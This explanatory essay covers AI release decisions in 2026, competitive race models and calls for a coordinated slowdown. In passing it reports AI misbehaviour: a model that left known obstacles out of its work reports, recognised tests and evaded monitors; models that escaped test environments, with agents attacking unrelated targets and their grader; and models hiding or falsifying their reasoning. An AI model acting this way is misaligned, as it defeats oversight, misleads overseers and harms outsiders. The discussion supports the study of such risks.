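Some reporters called this a delay and others a cancellation. OpenAI has not released a model named GPT-6.1 Astra since, so "cancelled" fits the outcome, but the company kept developing the Astra line.

This is the clearest case on record of OpenAI putting a safety test result ahead of a launch date. The decision came from the company's own researchers before any customer had complained, and it meant losing an obvious chance to show off a new model. But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old, and the company had released two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, so it had plenty to sell. Cancelling an upgrade is easier than withholding the only product that could compete with a rival's. OpenAI was also under scrutiny. It had just disclosed that its agents had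 entered government websites without authorisation, and it had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier.

Other releases went ahead. On 7 October OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for updated versions of the two smaller models. It covers tests for deception and obedience to restrictions. It also covers tests involving users under 18 and simulated mental health conversations, which would have been useful in a card for GPT-4o.

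OpenAI released the next Astra, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. For instance, it might deliver a finished report without mentioning that it never found one of the files. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, and adjusted them to refuse more of the dangerous requests.

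OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly for misreporting its work, then released another model that misreported its work more often than the one already on sale. Astra may have been far worse than the model OpenAI released, or seven weeks of waiting may have made the company more willing to accept a moderate fault. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart if they had both models' scores on the same tests.

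Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did, and was better at evading monitors in some tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, its behaviour outside tests could get worse from one version to the next while its scores stay the same. To detect this, testers would need situations that the model can't distinguish from real work, or methods that examine its internal activity instead of what it writes, and more days of the same testing would not provide either.

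### What outsiders would need to know

A system card describes the tests a company ran and how the model did. It usually includes much less about how the company decided to release the model, which is the part a deadline affects. The most useful addition would be a short timeline showing when the company finalized the model, when each group of testers had access, and which version each group saw. For o3, a timeline like this would have shown how long testers had with the model, information that instead came from anonymous employees.

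Companies should also publish their pass marks before testing starts. GPT-6.1 Astra missed "the bar" and GPT-6.2 Astra cleared it. The bar may have been the same for both, but a company that sets its bar after seeing the results can choose one that gives the outcome it needs. Companies should also publish a brief report on any model that fails. OpenAI would lose little by releasing the scores of a product it has decided not to sell, and those scores would show what it considers unacceptable.

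Outsiders would also learn a lot if they knew what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether the leaders agreed. If the group always recommends release, either the models are always ready or the reviewers have learned what the leaders want to hear. But reviewers may write less frankly if they expect the public to read their recommendations. Publishing only a yearly count of the recommendations that leaders overruled would avoid most of this problem.

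Some details should stay private, such as the exact tricks that still get past a safeguard. Independent auditors could check those in confidence, and OpenAI has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for the auditors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI.

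Under a fixed launch date, a tester who has found nothing by the deadline has in effect approved the model. A safety case would require the company to show that the model is safe, so an unfinished test would count against release. But a company that adopts this rule alone bears the losses from every delay. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI now argues that a laboratory that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors. It wants developers to agree on common thresholds that none of them may pass without showing that their safeguards work. The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or how a company would pass the check.

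## Why competition can reduce spending on safety: a formal model

The argument that a laboratory loses ground if it holds back alone is older than OpenAI. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute turned this argument into a short mathematical model. In the model, competition makes teams less careful, even though a disaster would hurt all of them.

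### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

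Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability about s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ on average. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. The follower therefore does better by winning when s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

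The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2, this gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the middle row, the follower gets 0.2 whether it undercuts the leader or gives up. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the less careful follower would win the race, because it could undercut the leader with a safety level just under 0.3 and do better than the 0.25 it would get by giving up.

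Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the best two.

### More information and more teams

To find the overall risk, the researchers had each team draw its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
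|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The table shows an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. When enmity is 0.5, teams that know everyone's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, because a team with a big lead knows it can be careful without losing the race.

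Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capabilities. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be a weak one that needs to take risks.

In the 2013 model, the competitor with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a weaker competitor sometimes wins. They found that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race less risky than knowing only one's own, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. The effect of information depends so much on the assumptions that the 2013 result is a poor argument for keeping test results secret.

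### How well the model fits chatbots

Nobody can measure s, Δ or e for a real company, so the model can at best show which changes make companies more or less careful. The chatbot market also differs from the race in several ways, which limits even that use.

AI competition has no single prize. Lawfare points out that it has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy what a leader learns, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover ahead. A company that launches late therefore loses some sales but not the whole race. For example, when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, it had another Astra on sale seven weeks later.

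Several companies also share the market, which suggests fairly low commercial enmity, because one company can do well even if its rivals do too. But their models are often about equally good, so the lead, Δ, is small. If Δ is 0.05 and enmity is only 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.25, so sharing the market doesn't help much when the leader is barely ahead.

Chatbots also differ from the original model in who gets hurt. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in that model a disaster hits every firm equally. Most chatbot failures hurt users, and perhaps the company responsible. If a disaster ruined only that company, a follower that gave up would get 1 − e whether or not the leader's product worked. It would undercut only when s − Δ > 1 − e, so a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 could choose a safety level of 0.7, instead of 0.4, without being undercut.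 *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of a race over many rounds, also puts the risk on the unsafe competitor alone.

This case is optimistic because the company pays for the harm it causes. If users bear all the harm, a company that cares only about profit has no reason to spend anything on safety.

### When companies can withdraw a product

A company can also withdraw a bad chatbot, as OpenAI did with its flattering update in April 2025. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes this option in a model of two companies, each of which can launch now or test privately and launch later. Public use reveals whether a product is safe, and the company withdraws an unsafe one. A company that launches alone keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives.

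This example uses the model's formulas with invented numbers. Private testing is perfect, and the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 10% chance that they are unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 10 in liability. Launching now loses 0.1 on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10), so the companies would do best if both waited. But a company that launches first also gains a larger share of the later market.

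| Share the first company keeps | Value of the extra share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.045 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.09 | Each launches if it expects the other to |
| 65% | 0.135 | Both launch now |

At 60%, the extra share isn't worth a loss of 0.1. But if both launch, each bears only 0.05 of the loss, so a company that expects its rival to launch will launch too. Each then earns 0.40, compared with 0.45 if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

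They also find that competition can have the opposite effect, making companies launch later than would be best for them jointly. If private tests are poor and the products probably have the same flaws, each company may wait for the other to launch and discover them.

The formal model fits chatbots least well where it assumes that one period of public use reveals whether a product is safe. Users noticed the April 2025 flattery within a weekend, but emotional reliance on a chatbot can take months to develop, and withdrawing the chatbot doesn't undo it.

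### Safety that buyers cannot see

Companies would compete to be safe if customers could recognise safety and pay for it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, sets out the conditions for this. Customers need accurate information about how risky a product is, and must prefer the safer one. The company also needs to know the risks and care about its long-term reputation. Where these conditions aren't met, liability law and regulation can give companies a reason to invest in safety.

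Pharmaceutical companies also gain from being early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and the market together make unsafe drugs expensive to sell. They expected these incentives to be weaker for AI, because buyers can't inspect a complex model, regulators struggle to assess one, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

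Economists call a market where buyers can't judge quality a "market for lemons", after the slang for a bad used car. Suppose people would pay $20 a month for a chatbot with good safeguards and $10 for one with poor safeguards, but can't tell which is which. If half of the chatbots have good safeguards, people will pay about $15 for any of them. A company that spends $16 a month per user because of its safeguards loses money, so it drops the safeguards or leaves the market, even if there is no race to be first.

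*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose in such a market. Participants could hand a decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad, in each of ten rounds. Without information about quality, people used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were, and they learned little from experience. When the researchers showed them each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they chose well enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

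Disclosure can therefore help even when it is incomplete. Erlei and colleagues note that sellers publish favourable results and withhold the rest. In theory, every company but the least safe should disclose voluntarily: the safest publishes its results, the second safest does so to avoid looking worse than it is, and so on. The researchers' experiment dealt with accuracy, which is easier to score than safety.

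Liability doesn't depend on buyers spotting a fault in advance. Choi and colleagues calculate that it should cover less than the full harm, because a company receives only part of the benefit it creates. If users gain twice the company's profit, the company should pay a third of the harm. That calculation assumes courts can identify the harm and who caused it, which is hard for chatbot effects that appear slowly.

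### What makes cooperation possible

Companies that would all prefer a safer race have a collective action problem, because each gains by cutting corners on safety but all end up worse off when everyone does. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation easier: companies trust one another, they gain a lot if all cooperate, they lose a lot if none does, a company that cooperates alone loses little, and a company that cheats while others cooperate gains little.

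Frontier companies do badly on the fourth condition. Anthropic, for example, gets most of its revenue from recent models, so a long delay that rivals didn't match would be very expensive. Competitor clauses in safety frameworks limit this cost, but they also make each company's promise less useful to the others.

The researchers suggest correcting misconceptions about AI development, sharing research, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. None of these requires companies to stop competing on price or quality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of how well these work in the long term is limited.

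Companies could also make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, they promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner must give away a quarter of the prize in the race with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5. Winning is then worth 0.75 instead of 1, while a rival's success is still worth 0.5. The follower undercuts only when 0.75(s − 0.2) > 0.5s, so the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

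### Where later models disagree

In the 2013 model, teams are more careful when a disaster would be worse. If a disaster is worth −1 instead of 0, the leader's safety level in the same example doubles to 0.8, because the difference between winning and losing matters less. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that competitors race however large a shared catastrophe would be. On this view, warning companies about the size of a disaster does little unless they would also bear separate losses from it.

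Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, are more optimistic, provided that companies can watch each other. In their model, two companies that can immediately see each other stop will keep developing only until the added risk of disaster outweighs the extra profit. Suppose another month of development would raise all of a company's future profits by 3% if its rival stood still. The company carries on if that month adds a 2% chance of disaster, but would rather stop if it adds 4%. If news of a stop travels slowly, or the companies don't trust each other to be rational, they may race until disaster strikes. Information helps here because it is about what a rival is doing, whereas in the 2013 model it is about how capable the rival is.

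Researchers also differ on what one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that a race becomes riskier with more firms, and that beyond a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect success to do them more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that in this model, rivals slow down if one company credibly commits to caution.

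*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories that slow down somewhat on their own but much more under a common rule. When they compete, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. The 75% is a scenario rather than an estimate. The large effect of competition is also partly built in, because Gan set the strength of competition so that laboratories would use half their computing power to make models more capable. When the starting risk is below about 12%, no strength of competition in the model leads them to use that much.

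### Observations that would tell the models apart

If the 2013 model is right, companies should test less when a rival is close behind and more when they have a clear lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, Emery-Xu and colleagues model competing states and find that a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a laboratory game developed less safely when they fell behind, though this main result came from exploratory analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. In a similar game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but each unsafe move raises the chance of losing everything. Comparing how long companies tested each model with how far ahead or behind they were at the time would show which pattern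 holds outside the laboratory.

In the model by Choi and colleagues, what matters most is how much of the market an early company keeps. The forecast of American chatbot use in 2026 implied that ChatGPT would have about 57% of the combined users of ChatGPT and Gemini, counting people who use both twice. This suggests a modest advantage from launching first, although Google's other products also bring Gemini users. If the advantage turned out to be negligible and companies still rushed, something else, perhaps investors, would have to be the cause.

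If customers can't see some aspects of a product's quality, companies would probably fix the faults customers notice and leave the others, even when no rival is close. OpenAI's response in April 2025 fits this prediction fairly well, since the version it restored also flattered users, though less obviously. A race for speed would probably also lead to more faults that customers can see, such as code that doesn't run.

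OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 tests how rivals respond to restraint. If rivals also slowed down, that would support the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, while a partial response would favour Gan's. Release dates alone can't show how rivals responded, because a company might have been late anyway. Researchers would need to know how much computing power rivals gave to training and safety work before and after OpenAI's announcement, and whether the rivals changed their plans because of it.

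## The case for releasing early, and the case for holding models back

A company that holds a model back loses sales and whatever it would have learned from the model's users. OpenAI considers that learning essential to safety. Anthropic has a different reason for selling frontier models. It believes a careful company at the front of the field can make its rivals more careful. Both companies still kept models from the public in 2026.

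### What wide release teaches

OpenAI was very cautious with GPT-2, a fairly weak model. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company later moved away from that approach. OpenAI now expects AI to improve gradually, so it thinks the best way to prepare for the next model is to "learn from the current system". It also wants releases to "give society time to adapt to changes".

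Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release, objected that the caution had been warranted and that releasing the model in stages was fully consistent with iterative deployment. That seems right, because iterative deployment doesn't require a company to give each model to everyone on the first day.

Developers are poor at predicting misuse, which is a good argument for watching how people use released models. Two years after it began giving outside developers access to its models, OpenAI wrote that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". Users also exposed the flattering GPT-4o update within a weekend. But wide use reveals a failure only if users complain or the company looks for it, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users before OpenAI began searching their conversations for signs of psychosis.

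Gradual adaptation also depends on how much each new model improves on the last. OpenAI has called the steady growth in models' usefulness "an advantage for safety", in a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. A school can change its exams once students start using chatbots, and a bank can change its security checks once criminals do. But if the bank needs a year to do this and a much stronger model arrives every four months, its new checks will always be designed for a model that is already out of date.

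The steps between models have become larger. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in test scores from its previous best model, then two months old, to Claude Mythos Preview. In September its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

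Release also lets people see what AI can do, and voters can hardly judge a technology they have never seen. A company can meet part of this need by publishing test results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not selling. However, outsiders couldn't check most of the results, and far fewer people will read 244 pages than try a chatbot.

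### Revenue and influence

Sales fund safety research as well as stronger models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A small nonprofit could not have done this. But if a company always spends a tenth of its budget on safety, doubling its revenue also doubles what it spends on everything else, including the capabilities that its safety staff have to keep up with.

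Income also creates pressure to earn more. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest public share sale on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Shareholders usually want sales to grow, and by Azhar's calculation over 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so the company has to keep releasing new ones. But investors don't always punish caution. Nolan reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% after Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model over safety concerns. This is weak evidence, because training had not yet begun and the model would have earned nothing for some time anyway.

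Anthropic's main argument for building frontier models is that doing so lets it influence other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this strategy a "Race to the Top." When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

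This mechanism is plausible, but there is little independent evidence of how much effect it has had. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that rivals having similar safety frameworks doesn't prove that Anthropic influenced them, since every company faces the same regulators. A better test would be to list practices that Anthropic adopted first and that no government was demanding, then see how soon each rival followed.

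Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has a drawback, since "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic kept the first Claude private in 2022 to avoid that. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not advance the frontier, and then released models that did. In a footnote, Amodei says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason for Anthropic to race less hard, especially since he considers even its standards "woefully inadequate".

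Whether a careful company should stay in the race depends on how much better the odds are if it wins and how much its presence worsens them by making everybody hurry, and nobody can measure either. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley imagines an 80% chance that things go well if the careful company builds powerful AI, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If the careful company has an even chance of winning, the overall chance is 70% if it stays and 60% if it leaves. But if the hurry it causes lowers both chances by more than ten percentage points, the world would be better off if it left. Another problem is that every company can believe it is the careful one.

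### Who bears the risk of learning in public

In a medical trial, doctors explain the risks, participants agree to take them, and an ethics committee can stop the study. People who opened ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 got a new model without these protections. They had accepted the terms of service, but they could not give informed consent to a fault OpenAI itself had not noticed. OpenAI trained with ratings from real users, whereas Williams and colleagues, partly for ethical reasons, used simulated people in their experiments on training with user ratings.

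Asking a billion people to approve every small update would be impractical, and most software updates do no harm. A company could still keep a tested version as the default and offer the newest one to adults who choose it. OpenAI promised something like this after the GPT-4o episode, but only in some cases.

The people who get hurt also rarely benefit from what the company learns. If a chatbot encourages a manic user to drive all night, the company may learn to recognise mania and make the next user safer, but that does not help the driver or anyone the driver hits. Hundreds of millions of people do get a useful tool, many of them for free. The total benefit is large, but each person's share is small, while the harm can ruin or end a few lives, often those of people who were already ill, isolated or very young.

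### What smaller trials could teach

Suppose a company gives a new model to 10,000 volunteers and then increases the number of users tenfold every two weeks. It would reach a billion people in ten weeks. A fault that quickly hurts one user in 10,000 would affect about one person in the first group and about ten by the time 100,000 people had the model. If ten cases were enough for the company to notice, it could stop the rollout there. If it had released the model to a billion people at once, the fault would have hurt about 100,000 of them.

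A fault that hurts one user in ten million would probably go unnoticed until at least the fourth group, but it would hurt only about 100 people out of a billion. So small trials are best at finding faults that would hurt the most people, and a company needs wide release mainly to find very rare ones.

Paid testers have some advantages over customers. The company can tell them the risks, interview them every week and ask whether they have stopped seeing their friends. But people in a crisis are unlikely to volunteer, and people who know they are in a test may behave differently. A ten-week test is too short to detect some kinds of dependence. To detect a small rise in rare symptoms such as delusions, a company would need more than a million people in each group of a trial, so it can't rely on volunteers alone.

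OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer can learn a lot about a model's failures from a small group of users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. It used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

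OpenAI says that this episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It does support learning from use in small steps, but the company learned these lessons without releasing the model to the public, so the episode is weak evidence that the first step should include a billion people.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic had its Mythos-class models by February 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The company said it did not plan to make this version generally available, though it eventually wanted ordinary users to have models of the same class. Willison, a programmer and blogger who was not among the project's trusted partners, quoted this statement and called the extra time for security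 teams "a reasonable trade-off".

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools. Even if only 100,000 did, two hundred partners would be just 0.2% of them, so nearly everyone who needed such a tool for defence had to wait. Those with access were still slowed by the need for people to check and repair the flaws the model found.

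In that same announcement, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, that it had not yet built them, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it put a Mythos-class model on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with safeguards added. The system passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

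Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week. Passing risky requests to a weaker model is also easier than teaching the stronger one exactly where to stop. The company admitted that the system would also divert some legitimate scientific and security work. Even so, a week is very little time to go from lacking the safeguards to relying on them for a public release, and the announcements don't explain what changed.

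Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei later listed the four-month wait among nine decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially. Amodei estimated that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending the decision when he made this estimate, but the cost was probably real, since Fable 5 sold at twice the price of the Opus models and Anthropic could have sold something like it months earlier.

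The defenders' head start was short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Constantin notes that by October Anthropic was already saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Restricted release gives defenders time only until another developer catches up, so it is most useful when they can finish a specific job before then.

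Anthropic also lost control of its schedule when, within days of the general release, the United States government ordered all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended under export control rules. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, places the order at the end of six months in which the company warned about AI, withheld its best model, called for an industry slowdown and then released the model anyway. Later Fable models were on the market by September.

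### Anthropic's pauses in autumn 2026

On 30 November, Amodei described three kinds of delay, which some news reports conflated. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both statements. Third, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

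Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effects of the training delay and of waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic said it would experiment with a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

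| Measure | Median delay in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

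The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Staff can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the later run begins from a better starting point. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, and the forecasts for the long waiting period are highly uncertain. But even if the true figure were five times higher, it would be only about two weeks. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

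The delay was meant to do more than postpone capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone any capabilities. The company should be able to say in January what it improved.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pre-training a set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The staff transfers make this less likely, and so does the risk of being caught, because Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and other organisations "employee-like access". Those evaluators could largely settle the question by reporting how the company used its computing power in the six months before and after the announcement.

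### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be safely released. In internal tests the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders considered the problem fixable, and others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely.

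Some of the researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson cited the delayed pre-training.

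Two dozen anonymous sources can't establish how common these doubts are at companies with thousands of employees. But the companies' actions are consistent with the sources' description of the models. OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Anthropic confirmed within a week that its safeguards were not good enough for its newest models. Those decisions don't refute the fear about profit, which is a prediction, because both companies still had strong products to sell.

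### Why keeping a model inside the company is not enough

Employees discussed whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. This would protect the public from some harms, such as a model flattering a lonely teenager or recommending a dangerous supplement.

A model held back from the public can still do damage, because developers give models tools, computing power and sometimes internet access during training and testing. Johnson reports that in summer 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and some broke into real systems while pursuing a goal. In the most serious case, involving Hugging Face, Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI agents attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to break into the program that graded them. The victims were outsiders who had never agreed to take part in a test,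 and not selling the models would not have protected them.

"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. Internal use can even be riskier in some respects. Staff may give a model access to the code and computers used to build the next model, which no customer could do. If the model introduces a hidden fault there, the fault could carry over into later models. Fewer people also see what an internal model does, and the company may feel less need to publish anything about it.

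OpenAI has begun to treat internal use as a kind of release, with an alignment test and monitoring for Astra, which Lehane (2026) mentions in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. This is sensible, but Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If so, monitoring that depends on reading a model's reasoning would miss some of what it does.

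Exclusive access also has disadvantages for everyone else. Mills describes a proposal for companies to keep frontier models to themselves and offer the public only particular products in fields such as science and mathematics. A few executives would decide which diseases the strongest AI worked on and which businesses and governments it helped. Independent researchers could not study the models, and voters would learn what existed only through leaks. A company that could not sell its best model would also be tempted to earn money by using it to compete with firms that had no comparable model.

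Restricting a model to a few outside partners reduces these problems somewhat, because the partners can report what they see, but the company still chooses the partners.

### The calls for a common slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI slowed some of its own work in August. TechSpot points out that OpenAI announced this just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. Sanders may have influenced the decision, although the break-in at Hugging Face had already given OpenAI a strong reason.

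On 9 September Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. A few days later, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments try to reach an understanding with countries such as China. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), Altman and Musk quickly supported Amodei's call, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously, and the White House objected.

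In his November essay, Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally. A government agency could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei considered slowing progress either by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research or by stopping a model from passing certain capability levels until safety had improved enough. He preferred the second approach because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers limits on computing power. An agency can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe.

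Both essays reject a general halt. Amodei argues that it is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver needs to stop rather than slow down a little. Häggström supposes for the sake of argument that Claude will reach a dangerous level after six more generations, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add up to at most 12 weeks.

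Other critics suspect the companies of protecting themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Large companies can afford audits and lawyers that a small competitor cannot, and if everyone slows down together, whoever is ahead may stay ahead. Amodei acknowledges that advantage in his September essay, writing that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Rivals that agree to hold back products can also break competition law, which is why Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support.

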